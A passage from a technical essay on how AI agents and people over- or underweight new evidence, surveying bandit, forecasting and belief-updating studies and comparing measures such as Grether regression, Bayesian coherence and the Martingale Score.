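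An agent that updates slowly can look as if it overweights its first few results. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested versions of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on two options that each gave a reward 25% of the time. At the least random setting, the models chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90% or more of the runs, and they rarely switched after a loss. The researchers fitted a learning rule to the choices and found gains of only 0.09 to 0.22 and a very strong preference for the option with the higher estimate. On that reading, an early success puts one option ahead, and later failures lower its estimate too little to make the model switch.

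The fit is weak evidence about the gain. The parameter for how strictly a model follows its estimates reached the upper limit the researchers had allowed, and they leave open whether this reflects the models or a flaw in the fitted rule. The rule also starts every estimate at zero, so an option that has produced a reward once keeps a higher estimate than one that never has, whatever the gain. The models also had to answer with a single token, which left no room for reasoning.

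A language model also brings expectations from its training, and these can act like the heavy prior that starts on the wrong side of 0.5. In Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), *Semantic Bandits*, three options paid about 75, 50 and 25, and in the simplest version the payoffs never varied, so one try of each would have settled the matter. With random strings as labels, Qwen3-32B did about as well as UCB. When the option labelled "Highest" paid the least, its regret rose to between 71% and 90% of the maximum, depending on the scenario. OLMo-3.1-32B reached 100% in one scenario, which means it chose the worst option every time. The labels mostly failed to mislead Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but its regret reached 56% on a clothing recommendation task with plausible but misleading product labels. (Each figure rests on ten runs.)

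Negative payoffs made the models explore much more. Austin and colleagues suggest that models judge a payoff against the scale they expect. A payoff of 25 looks acceptable to an agent that has never seen 75, but a loss prompts it to try something else.

### Reasoning and newer models

Reasoning before each choice helps agents interpret evidence more than it helps them gather it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated the two skills with a game of four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. The presses earn nothing, so the researchers could split each player's losses into those from pressing the wrong buttons and those from drawing the wrong conclusion. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the losses from wrong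 conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and those from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several reasoning models drew conclusions as well as the human players did, but every model sampled worse than the humans. Greedy button choice can't explain the worse sampling, because the best strategy in this game is to keep pressing the button that currently looks most likely to be biased.

The problem is harder when payoffs change over time. In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 explored about as much as people when choosing between two options with stable payoffs. With four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, people directed their exploration better and had the lowest regret, although some thinking models came close.

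*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tests the most recent models in these experiments, Opus 4.7, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, alongside the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model runs a simulated laboratory campaign with 60 measurements and 160,000 candidates, most of which don't work. Each measurement has an error of about 7%, so the model must repeatedly choose between measuring a new candidate and rechecking a promising one. On an artificial set of candidates, two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements for repeats. Opus 4.7 and the two older models used 75% to 94%, GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%.

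All five models finished with a worse candidate than either script did. The gap was modest. The models' picks were worth 7.62 to 7.76, compared with 7.87 for the weaker script's, on a scale where the starting candidate was worth 6.87 and the best possible candidate 8.76. The researchers had tuned the weaker script after the runs. On data from a real protein, GPT-6.1 Sol finished ahead of every script, though its lead was uncertain.

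The three models' heavy re-testing seems to come from running short of ideas about what to try next, rather than from distrust of single readings, which would be underweighting. They still spent half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats when every reading was exact. A list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, while a running summary of their results barely changed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses do look like overweighting. It explored about as well as the weaker script, but then often chose a candidate because of one lucky reading. When Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns with a final round of re-tests, they recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing wrongly.

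Similar failures occur in longer tasks. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must work out the hidden rules of an environment, includes a manual analysis of 47 runs that Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed. In 38 of them, the agent settled too early on a poor strategy without testing alternatives systematically. In 13, it kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model explores well enough to succeed.

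### Prompts, bonuses and training

The simplest remedy is to make the agent try every option once. When Schmied and colleagues did this, the largest Gemma 2 model performed nearly as well as UCB, so it could judge the options well enough once it had tried them all. This only works when there are few options.

Instructions to explore are less dependable. When Austin and colleagues warned models that labels might mislead and told them to explore, the models tried more options. This usually lowered regret when the labels were misleading and raised it when they were helpful, by amounts that varied widely between models and tasks. Choi and colleagues found that agents told to balance exploration against exploitation often did worse than agents that picked their peers at random. Performance improved substantially when the peers were instead chosen by an algorithm similar to UCB, with an explicit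 bonus for uncertainty. Making a model's output more random is a poor substitute for such an algorithm. When Wang and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 on two options that paid off 75% and 25% of the time, its successes fell from 74 to 50 in 100 choices.

Training can make a model try more of its options. After Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 2 model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, it tried 12 percentage points more of the options. Adding a reward during training for trying each new option raised that share further, from about 50% to 70%.

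An agent can earn a higher average reward and still be more likely to lock in to a worse option. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on bandit problems in several ways, including rewarding them for making the same choice as UCB. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way chose the best of five options 86% of the time over 300 rounds, up from 63% before training. But in 9.4% of runs it never chose the best option in the second half, compared with 0% before training, 4.7% for UCB and 25% for a purely greedy rule. Each method had only 64 runs, so the difference from UCB is six runs against three and could be due to chance. However, the other trained versions also abandoned the best option more often than the untrained model did.

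The model's written reasoning suggests a cause. In 98% of cases it used a formula much like UCB's, but with log(*N* + 1) in place of log *t*. That bonus depends only on how often the model has tried the option, so it doesn't grow while the model chooses other options, and nothing leads the model to try that option again.

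## When does underweighting new evidence do lasting harm?

In the speed tests, the new library was either permanently faster or permanently slower, so an agent that learned at half speed only needed more time. But new releases can change a library's speed, and a build that takes 20 minutes in spring may take 35 by autumn. An agent that learns too slowly may never catch up with such changes.

### Tracking a quantity that moves

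Take the running estimate of the build time again, updated with a constant gain *g*. Suppose the true build time shifts a little before every build, up or down at random, and that these shifts have variance *q* (the average squared size of a shift). Each measurement also contains random noise with variance *r*. The shift changes how wrong the old estimate is. The update then shrinks that error and lets in some noise:

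new error = (1 − *g*) × (old error − shift) + *g* × noise

The old error, the shift and the noise are independent, so their variances add. In the long run the error variance *P* settles at the value that one more update leaves unchanged:

*P* = (1 − *g*)²(*P* + *q*) + *g*²*r*

Solving for *P* gives

*P* = ((1 − *g*)²*q* + *g*²*r*) / (*g*(2 − *g*))

The part with *q* is the error from lagging behind the truth, and the part with *r* is the error from reacting to noise. Suppose a typical measurement is off by a minute (*r* = 1) and the true build time typically shifts by a tenth of a minute between builds (*q* = 0.01).

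| Gain *g* | Long-run error variance without drift | Long-run error variance with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 5.0 |
| 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| 0.475 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Plain average of all measurements | 0 | grows without limit |

Without drift, only overweighting does lasting damage. A gain of 0.5 leaves an error variance of 0.33 forever, while averaging all the data reduces it toward zero. With drift, the best gain is about 0.095. A gain five times too high gives an error variance of 0.32 and a gain five times too low gives 0.27, so moderate mistakes in either direction do about the same harm.

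Extreme mistakes don't. An agent with a gain of 1 believes the latest measurement and forgets the rest, so its error is never worse than the noise in one measurement. With a gain of 0.001, the error variance is 5.0, which means the estimate is typically off by more than two minutes, and halving the gain again roughly doubles the variance. Under drift, overweighting has a bounded cost and underweighting doesn't. (This holds for gains up to 1. An agent with a higher gain overshoots every measurement, and its error grows without limit as the gain approaches 2.)

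This damage builds slowly. An agent that starts with a perfect estimate and a gain of 0.001 takes about 350 builds to get halfway to its long-run error. The result also depends on the quantity being able to keep drifting away from its starting value. If the build time always returns to around 20 minutes, an agent that always estimates 20 minutes has an error variance equal to the variance of build times. It does worse than the agent with a gain of 1 only if that variance exceeds the variance of the measurement noise.

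Slow learners do worse under a steady trend than under random drift. If every build takes 0.1 minutes longer than the last, the estimate trails the truth by 0.1 × (1 − *g*)/*g*, which is about one minute at a gain of 0.095 and five at 0.019. *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (2020) derives that, for small gains, the added squared error grows as 1/*g* under random drift and as 1/*g*² under a trend. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) proves a bound with the same trade-off for a wider class of problems. In that bound, a larger step reduces the error from a bad starting estimate and from a moving target, but increases the error from noise.

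The plain average is the right estimate only if the build time never changes. Its gain shrinks with each build, so each new measurement moves it less. This removes the noise, but in the long run it also stops the estimate from adapting. *Performance Limits of Stochastic Sub-Gradient Learning, Part I* (2015) describes the same effect for shrinking step sizes in training. In the example with drift, the average of all measurements becomes less accurate than the latest measurement alone after about 300 builds.

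### A claim that stops being true

The truth of a yes-or-no claim can also change. Suppose the new version is faster for the first 100 speed tests, and then a release makes it slower. An agent that applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the answer never changes will have seen about 20 more favourable results than unfavourable ones, and it needs roughly another 100 tests to cancel that lead out. The agent with base-rate neglect keeps only 90% of its old log-odds at each test, which stops it from ever becoming sure of a stable fact but also lets it notice the change, typically after about seven tests.

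The agent is slow because it assumes a stable world, not because it uses Bayes' rule. A Bayesian agent that allows for some chance of change at every step also discounts old evidence, and by that benchmark the slow agent underweights new evidence.

Giving each new test more weight doesn't help here. Doubling every signal on the log-odds scale (*c* = 2) doubles the old lead along with the new evidence, so the agent changes its mind no sooner. With the update weight *k*, overweighting is the worse error. By the time of the release, an agent with *k* = 2 gives the new truth only a tiny probability, which then tends to shrink further. The agent can therefore stay permanently convinced of a claim that was true when it learned it. An agent with *k* = 0.5 recovers in about a third of the time it spent becoming certain. So the harm under drift comes from holding on to old evidence. Unlike a low *k*,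 a low gain automatically makes the agent do this, because one number sets both how much it learns and how much it forgets.

Some language models give old evidence less weight. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, showed small open models a series of 100 observations, such as rolls of a loaded die whose favoured face changed halfway. A Bayesian filter that discounts old evidence matched the models' predictions better than one with perfect memory, which kept giving the outdated rolls full weight.

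### Deadlines and irreversible losses

Even in a stable world, a delay becomes a permanent loss if the agent has to act before it has finished learning. Suppose it must decide after ten speed tests whether to adopt the new version. Adoption gains 1 if the new version is faster and loses 4 if it is slower, so it is worth doing only if the probability that the new version is faster is above 0.8. Starting from a probability of 0.5, a Bayesian adopts if at least seven of the ten tests are favourable, while an agent that gives each test half its weight (*c* = 0.5) needs at least nine.

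If the new version really is faster, the Bayesian adopts it 38% of the time and the underweighting agent 5%. After 100 tests the figures would be 96% and 91%, so the deadline causes nearly all of the damage. Averaged over both possibilities, the Bayesian gains 0.08 and the underweighting agent 0.02. Overweighting is still unsafe with a deadline. An agent with *c* = 2 adopts after only six favourable tests and loses 0.016 on average, which is worse than ignoring the tests.

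Irreversible losses are a more serious problem, because the evidence that would correct the agent arrives after the damage. Suppose an agent is about to delete an old database and gives a 1% probability to the backup being incomplete. A check then raises a warning that is 20 times as likely if the backup is incomplete. Pausing to investigate costs one hour, and losing the data would cost 20, so the agent should pause if the probability is above 5%. Bayes' rule gives 17%. An agent with *c* = 0.5 gets only 4%, so it deletes the database, at an expected loss of 3.4 hours instead of one. (An agent with *k* = 0.5 reaches 9% and pauses. The two kinds of half weight differ most when a strong signal contradicts a confident belief.)

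Overreacting to a warning usually does less harm. If the warning were only three times as likely with an incomplete backup as with a complete one, the correct probability of an incomplete backup would be 3%. An agent with *c* = 2 would reach 8% and pause unnecessarily, wasting at most an hour. But the harm depends on how the agent responds. If it wipes a server because it suspects an intrusion, a false alarm causes irreversible loss. Designers of alarms have long traded false alarms against slow detection, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the monitoring of deployed models in those terms.

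### People overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones

A warning like the one about the backup is a strong signal, and people tend to underreact to those. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 participants a card from one of two decks with opposite mixes of diamonds and spades, and asked how likely it was that the card came from each deck. They varied the mix to produce 16 signal strengths, from almost worthless to nearly decisive. Participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. They overreacted to signals that were right less than 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger ones.

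Their explanation is that people can easily tell which way a signal points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so they shade their guess towards a middling strength, which is too high for weak signals and too low for strong ones. The effect was larger in people whose answers were more erratic, and it shrank with practice. The effect also helps explain why Edwards and his successors found so much conservatism. Among the comparable earlier experiments that Benjamin surveyed, all those that showed people a single signal used one that was right at least 60% of the time.

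The pattern also appears outside card games. Another 500 participants, all basketball fans, overreacted to baskets scored early in a game and underreacted to late ones, which better predict the winner. A Bayesian's beliefs should on average move only as much as uncertainty falls, so Augenblick and colleagues could test real markets without knowing the correct belief. In about 260,000 sporting events and 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index, beliefs moved too much when the outcome was far off, and that excess disappeared or reversed near the end.

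A later experiment in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) supports the slope more clearly than the overreaction. People gave more weight to the weaker of two signals, but did not overreact to a signal that was right 60% of the time. The curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted gives such a signal a weight of only 1.09, so the two results are fairly close.

People also choose evidence badly. In a 2023 working-paper version of Augenblick and colleagues' study, participants who could buy signals bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

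A uniform correction would make the underweighting of strong evidence worse. Suppose an agent treats weak signals as twice as strong as they are, so its designer halves the weight it gives to all evidence. If the agent also underweights strong signals, as people do, its weight on a strong signal falls from about 0.68 to 0.34. In the backup example, the correction lowers the agent's estimate from 7% to 3%, so it deletes the database instead of pausing.

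The human pattern could even lock in a false belief, because it can give different weights to different results of the same check. A check might raise an alarm on 2% of days if the backups are broken and on 0.1% of days if they are fine. An alarm is then strong evidence that the backups are broken, and a quiet day is very weak evidence that they are fine. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve for lopsided signals. Extended to this case, it gives an alarm about half its proper weight and a quiet day nearly five times its proper weight. If the backups are broken, the quiet days outweigh the alarms, and an agent with these weights eventually becomes certain that the backups are fine. Nobody has tested people on a sequence like this, so the example shows only what the fitted weights imply.

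### Stable and unstable settings

The best gain depends on how much the world changes, and people don't adjust theirs enough. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) asked people to forecast the next value of a demand series. Each series contained temporary shocks, which are the noise of the tracking formula, and in most conditions also permanent shocks, which are its drift. With *W* as the ratio of the two variances, *q*/*r*, the best gain is

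*g* = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/*W*))

This gain minimises the error in the tracking formula, and it equals 0.095 in the build-time example when *W* = 0.01. In the most stable condition, which had no permanent shocks, the best long-run gain was 0 and people's gain was 0.39. In an unstable condition, where permanent shocks were typically four times as large as temporary ones, the best gain was 0.94 and people's gain was 0.70.

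In *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, Katok and Hyndman (2023) repeated these two conditions with 135 students in Dallas and 139 in Michigan, and found the same errors in both places. Massey and Wu had earlier named this pattern system neglect in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, where they proposed that people react mainly to the signals they see and only secondarily to the system that produces them.

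In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave the forecasting task to 11 language models, and all of them also reacted too much to stable demand and too little to unstable demand. The models were older, and none used a reasoning mode.

| Forecaster | Gain with stable demand | Gain with unstable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 | 0.94 |
| People, original experiment | 0.39 | 0.70 |
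| People, Dallas | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| People, Michigan | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

(The paper on language models gives human gains of 0.59 and 0.89, higher than in any of these three samples, so its conclusion that every model reacts less than people do is doubtful. Both gains of LLaMA 70B are close to those in the original experiment.)

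Kremer and colleagues found that the bias hurt people's performance more in stable settings than in unstable ones, which counts against treating underreaction as the bigger problem. Taken at face value, the fitted gains give the same ranking if the loss is measured relative to the error of the best possible forecast. A gain of 0.39 adds 24% to that forecast's mean squared error with stable demand, while a gain of 0.70 adds only 7% with unstable demand, where large shocks make every forecast poor. In absolute terms, however, the loss is about five times as large with unstable demand.

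GPT-4's gains show that no single fixed correction can make such an agent accurate in both stable and unstable settings. In units of the noise variance, its error is 0.09 with stable demand, where its gain is 0.16, and 13 with unstable demand, where its gain is 0.33. Repeating the latest demand figure would give an error of 1. Halving both gains reduces the stable error to 0.04 but raises the unstable one to 37. Doubling them cuts the unstable error to 2.6 but raises the stable one to 0.20. A gain that adapts to the rate of change could serve both settings.

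### Agents whose environment has changed

Recent agents also adapt poorly when a rule changes without notice. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had eight models work out a hidden rule for choosing among four actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one factor in the rule and reversed the effect of another. The six models that had learned something useful lost an average of 26.9 percentage points of accuracy in the first batch of decisions after the change. Any learner would lose some accuracy at first, but in the last two batches these models were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier accuracy.

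In 36.3% of the episodes where a comparison was possible, the agent described the rule exactly the same way before and after the change. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 65.6%. Agents missed the reversed factor more often than the replaced one. They noticed only the replacement in 17.7% of episodes and only the reversal in 4.1%.

These failures may not all be underweighting, because the agents chose their own experiments and some may never have seen clear evidence of the change. For most of the stronger models, the agent identified the change better in episodes where it repeated more of its old experiments. But forcing the agents to experiment more didn't raise their scores, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the models chose uninformative experiments.

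Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two problems in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They took tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal and changed something a successful solution had relied on, for instance by making a folder read-only. Average success rates across seven models fell by 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points on three sets of tasks. The altered tasks are harder in themselves, which explains part of the drop, but telling the agents about the change recovered a substantial share of the lost performance. The agents had often found evidence of the change themselves without working out what it meant, and the weaker ones tended to repeat the failed approach and then give up.

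Other models change their answers too readily. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, fed 14 models long texts in small pieces and asked the same questions after each piece. The correct answers changed almost five times on average. Some models usually caught each new fact but were then distracted from it, switching answers when nothing relevant had happened. Others missed entire periods during which a different answer was correct. Two models could have similar accuracy for these opposite reasons, so an instruction to update more cautiously would help one and harm the other.

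A single model can also need different corrections for different tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested several ways of updating Qwen3-8B on new subject areas, sequences of agent tasks, noisy gradual drift and sudden changes of fact, and found that these four settings required different update behaviours.

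## How can the weight an agent gives to evidence be measured?

To correct an agent's updating, a designer has to know whether it overweights or underweights evidence, and by how much. When the designer controls the evidence, as with the speed tests, they can compare the agent's beliefs with the Bayesian benchmark. When an agent reads the news or reviews a research paper, nobody knows the correct likelihood ratios, so the designer can only look for patterns in the agent's beliefs that Bayesian updating would not produce.

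### When the strength of the evidence is known

Adding a constant and an error term turns Grether's formula into a regression. The designer runs the agent through many starting beliefs and signals, records each posterior, and finds the values of *c* (the weight on the new signal) and *d* (the weight on the old belief) that fit best. The starting beliefs have to vary, because *d* has no effect on updates from 0.5. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports an experiment on people in which each signal was as strong as one speed test. The experiment found a *c* above 1 and a *d* below 1, so the participants overreacted to new signals and also discounted their earlier beliefs.

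A single *c* can hide opposite errors. Suppose an agent gives double weight to tests that are right 60% of the time and half weight to tests that are right 95% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the regression gives a *c* of about 0.53, because the strong signals dominate the fit. Augenblick and colleagues found that people also tend to overweight weak signals and underweight strong ones. It is safer to estimate *c* separately for weak and strong signals, and for signals that agree and disagree with the agent's existing beliefs.

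The regression also assumes that the error is the same at every starting belief. This is true of an agent with *c* = 2 but not of one with *k* = 2. The two agents differ clearly only when they are nearly certain, so the designer should include some extreme starting beliefs.

Another choice is whose likelihood ratio to use. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares each reported posterior with the one that follows from the model's own stated priors and likelihoods. This tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it judges the source correctly, so an agent that mistakes a 60/40 test for an 80/20 test would pass if it updated consistently with that mistake.

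Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, also take the likelihoods from the model. They use its word probabilities to estimate how likely it finds a piece of evidence under each of two answers, and how far that evidence shifts its odds between them. Their Bayesian coherence coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the two:

BCC = correlation(log likelihood ratio, change in log-odds)

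The BCC is a correlation, so it ignores scale, and an agent that always moves exactly a tenth as far as it should has a perfect BCC of 1. The slope of the fitted line is a better guide to the weight an agent gives to evidence. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the study had a BCC of 0.74 but a slope of only 0.46, which means that its odds typically shifted less than half as far as its measured likelihoods implied. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) report both measures in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, and in some of their games they calculate the expected updates from an opponent's known strategy instead of asking the model.

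A third approach compares the agent's whole set of probabilities with an exact calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, do this in invented worlds where an agent identifies proteins from noisy measurements. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the hypotheses *h*:

divergence = Σ *P*(*h*) × log(*P*(*h*) / *Q*(*h*))

Here *P* is the Bayesian probability and *Q* is the agent's. The divergence is zero only if the two agree everywhere. This version heavily penalizes agents that discard a hypothesis too early. If Bayes' rule gives two hypotheses 80% and 20% and the agent rules out the less likely one, the divergence is 2.3. If the Bayesian probability of a hypothesis is zero and the agent still gives it 20%, the divergence is only 0.22. The 2.3 depends on what value replaces the agent's zero, because a probability of exactly zero would make the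 divergence infinite. Filbry and colleagues use one in a million. With one in a thousand, the divergence would be 0.88.

Their benchmark uses the same experimental results as the model, so a poor choice of experiments doesn't affect the comparison. They also compare the model with a Bayesian agent that chooses its own experiments, which includes the effect of the model choosing badly. In both comparisons, an early mistake remains in the agent's beliefs, so a later divergence doesn't show that the latest update was wrong. To measure the weight the agent gave to evidence in a single update, the designer has to apply Bayes' rule to the agent's own previous belief and compare the result with its new belief.

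### When only the beliefs are known

If a Bayesian agent expected tomorrow's evidence to raise its belief from 0.7 to 0.8, it would already believe 0.8. It can expect to change its mind, but it can't predict the direction. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this property into a test. Across many questions, they fit the change in belief to the starting belief:

new belief − old belief = *M* × old belief + constant + error

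The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which is entrenchment. A negative score means beliefs tend to return towards the middle, which usually indicates overreaction.

The score should be zero for a Bayesian only if its starting beliefs are right on average. Suppose an overconfident agent gives one group of claims a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, when 70% of the first group and 30% of the second are true. It then learns the answers and updates perfectly by accepting all of them. Its average belief falls from 0.9 to 0.7 in the first group and rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second, which gives a score of −0.5 entirely because of its starting beliefs. He et al. measured how beliefs changed while models reasoned or debated with copies of themselves, without new outside evidence, so their mostly positive scores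 reflect how the models reason more than how they weigh evidence.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, propose a related test. They compare how much someone's beliefs move with how much more certain that person becomes:

- movement = the sum of (new belief − old belief)² over all updates
- uncertainty = belief × (1 − belief)
- excess movement = movement − (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end)

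For a Bayesian with correct starting beliefs, excess movement averages zero, whatever the evidence. For example, one speed test moves a Bayesian's belief from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4. The movement is 0.01, and uncertainty also falls by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. Positive excess movement means that an agent keeps changing its mind without becoming correspondingly more certain.

Augenblick and Rabin simulated agents that saw 20 signals, each right 75% of the time, and then the true answer. The ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction came close to *c*, at 0.73 for *c* = 0.75 and 1.27 for *c* = 1.25. But agents that discounted their old evidence also moved too much, with a ratio of 2.44 for *d* = 0.75. To tell these faults apart, one has to compare movement and certainty separately with a Bayesian's, which again requires known evidence. Overweighting signals increases both, while discounting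 old evidence eventually produces more movement and less certainty.

The test needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 300 speed tests when beliefs are near even odds. A single series of beliefs can move so much that a Bayesian would almost never produce it, but a series that moves very little could still come from a Bayesian who received only weak evidence.

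### Seven agents and one speed test

The measures can disagree about the same agent. Suppose an agent has many claims to judge. It gives half of them a probability of 0.7 and the other half 0.3, and both figures are right on average. It then runs one speed test on each claim. Exact calculation gives the following average scores:

| Agent | Fitted *c* | Fitted *d* | BCC | Divergence | Martingale Score | Excess movement |
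|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the test | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0.017 | 0 | 0 |
| *k* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| *k* = 2 | 2.11 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.004 | +0.008 | −0.001 |
| *c* = 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.016 | −0.061 | +0.005 |
| *d* = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.019 | −0.460 | +0.037 |

Ignoring the test and doubling its weight give nearly the same divergence, because divergence measures size but not direction. A belief that never moves scores zero on both the Martingale Score and excess movement, so neither measure can show that an agent uses evidence. Augenblick and Rabin note that someone who misses a signal will still pass their test, which they consider reasonable in some settings because a rational person can fail to notice something. It would be a serious problem if an agent passed while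 ignoring warnings in its logs. A designer can check for this by inserting evidence of known strength and seeing whether the agent responds.

The zeros for *k* = 0.5 and *k* = 2 are more surprising. They occur because the update weight *k* multiplies every Bayesian move by the same factor, and those moves average zero when the starting belief is correct. An agent with *k* = 2 becomes detectable only after its beliefs have grown too extreme and later results start to pull them back. Even then, if the agent starts at 0.5 and runs two tests, its Martingale Score for the second update is only −0.034.

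### Noise that looks like overreaction

Errors in measuring an agent's beliefs can be larger than these effects. Suppose a reading of 0.8 is 0.1 too high. The next reading has a new error, so it will probably be lower even if the agent's belief hasn't changed. Over many questions, high readings tend to fall and low ones to rise, as they would if the agent were overreacting.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, derive the size of this bias. For a rational agent, the uncorrected Martingale Score tends towards

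*M* = −noise variance / (variance of the true beliefs + noise variance)

In the example with seven agents, the starting beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a perfectly rational agent scores −0.01/(0.04 + 0.01), or −0.2. This is more than three times the true score of the agent that doubles every signal. Noise also adds twice its variance to excess movement at each update. Here that is 0.02, compared with 0.005 from doubling every signal. Augenblick and Rabin had derived this second effect but thought it small for realistic errors in their data.

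To correct the Martingale Score, Akke and colleagues use the reading before the starting one:

corrected *M* = covariance(change in belief, previous reading) / covariance(starting reading, previous reading)

The error in the previous reading has nothing to do with the errors in the two readings that make up the change, so the bias disappears. For excess movement, they estimate the noise from successive changes. A reading that is too high makes the change before it too large and the change after it too small, so noise leaves a negative correlation between them. In a simulation with a noisily measured Bayesian agent, the corrections brought the Martingale Score from −0.035 to +0.002 and excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001. (The paper credits Claude Opus 4.8 with noticing the bias during a search for bugs, though its proposed fix was incomplete.)

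The corrections assume that reading errors average zero and are independent from one reading to the next. The correction for excess movement will remove some real overreaction along with the noise, because an agent that overreacts and then reverses itself produces a negative correlation between successive changes, as noise does. If there is no earlier reading, a designer can take two independent readings of the starting belief and use the second in place of the missing one.

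Noise affects the other measures too. If a fifth of the variance in the measured prior log-odds is noise, the regression gives a Bayesian agent a *d* of 0.8, as if it discounted old evidence. If half the variance in the measured likelihood ratios is noise, a Bayesian agent gets a slope of 0.5 and a BCC of 0.71. These are close to the figures for the Llama model, so noisy likelihood measurements may partly explain its low slope.

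### Ways to read a belief

The simplest way to measure an agent's belief is to ask it for a probability. The question and answer then become part of the context and can affect later beliefs, so it is safer to ask in a copy of the session and discard the copy. Filbry and colleagues also check whether the stated probabilities are coherent. If a model gives one outcome 0.6 and the only alternative 0.5, a bookmaker could sell it bets on both for a total of 1.1 and never pay out more than 1. They check coherence both within one chat and across separate chats, since a model may be consistent in one conversation but give different answers in the next.

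Researchers with access to a model's word probabilities can use those instead of asking the model for its estimate. They can treat the odds between two answer words as the model's posterior, but *Represented but misread* (2026) cautions that this is an idealisation when the model puts only about half of its probability on those words, as the base models in that study did.

To measure a model's beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the hidden fact from the model's internal activity. The classifiers' predictions were usually more accurate than the model's own statements. However, a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, and when the researchers pushed the internal activity towards a different belief, the model's actions changed only slightly.

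Actions show what an agent relies on, but they are a coarse measure. Following Edwards's definition, a designer could offer the agent a choice between a fixed payment and a prize of 1 if the claim is true, and raise the payment until the agent switches to it. Akke and colleagues infer beliefs from the candidates that a model selects for an experiment, and mix the observed shares with a uniform guess because each batch is small. For a protein position with 20 possible amino acids and a batch of ten candidates, the uniform guess gets two thirds of the weight, so even if all ten candidates have the same amino acid there, the inferred belief in it is only 37%. An agent may also select a candidate because it is uncertain about that candidate, which makes the inferred belief too high.

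A judge model can read the agent's written reasoning and estimate how confident it is. In Akke and colleagues' study, these estimates correlated at 0.76 with the beliefs inferred from actions. He and colleagues' main judge correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with other judge models and, on small samples, at 0.72 and 0.88 with two human readers. Judges that agree this closely can still bias the Martingale Score substantially. If two equally good judges correlate at 0.78 and their errors are independent, noise makes up 22% of the variance in their readings, and a rational agent would score −0.22 instead of 0. Independent noise lowers scores, so it can't explain He and colleagues' positive ones, but a judge that reads the end of a long argument as more confident than its beginning could produce them.

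### A proposed test of recovery

These measures describe updates but don't directly show whether a false belief will last. A more direct test would mislead an agent on purpose and record how long it takes to correct its belief. The following design is a proposal, not an established benchmark.

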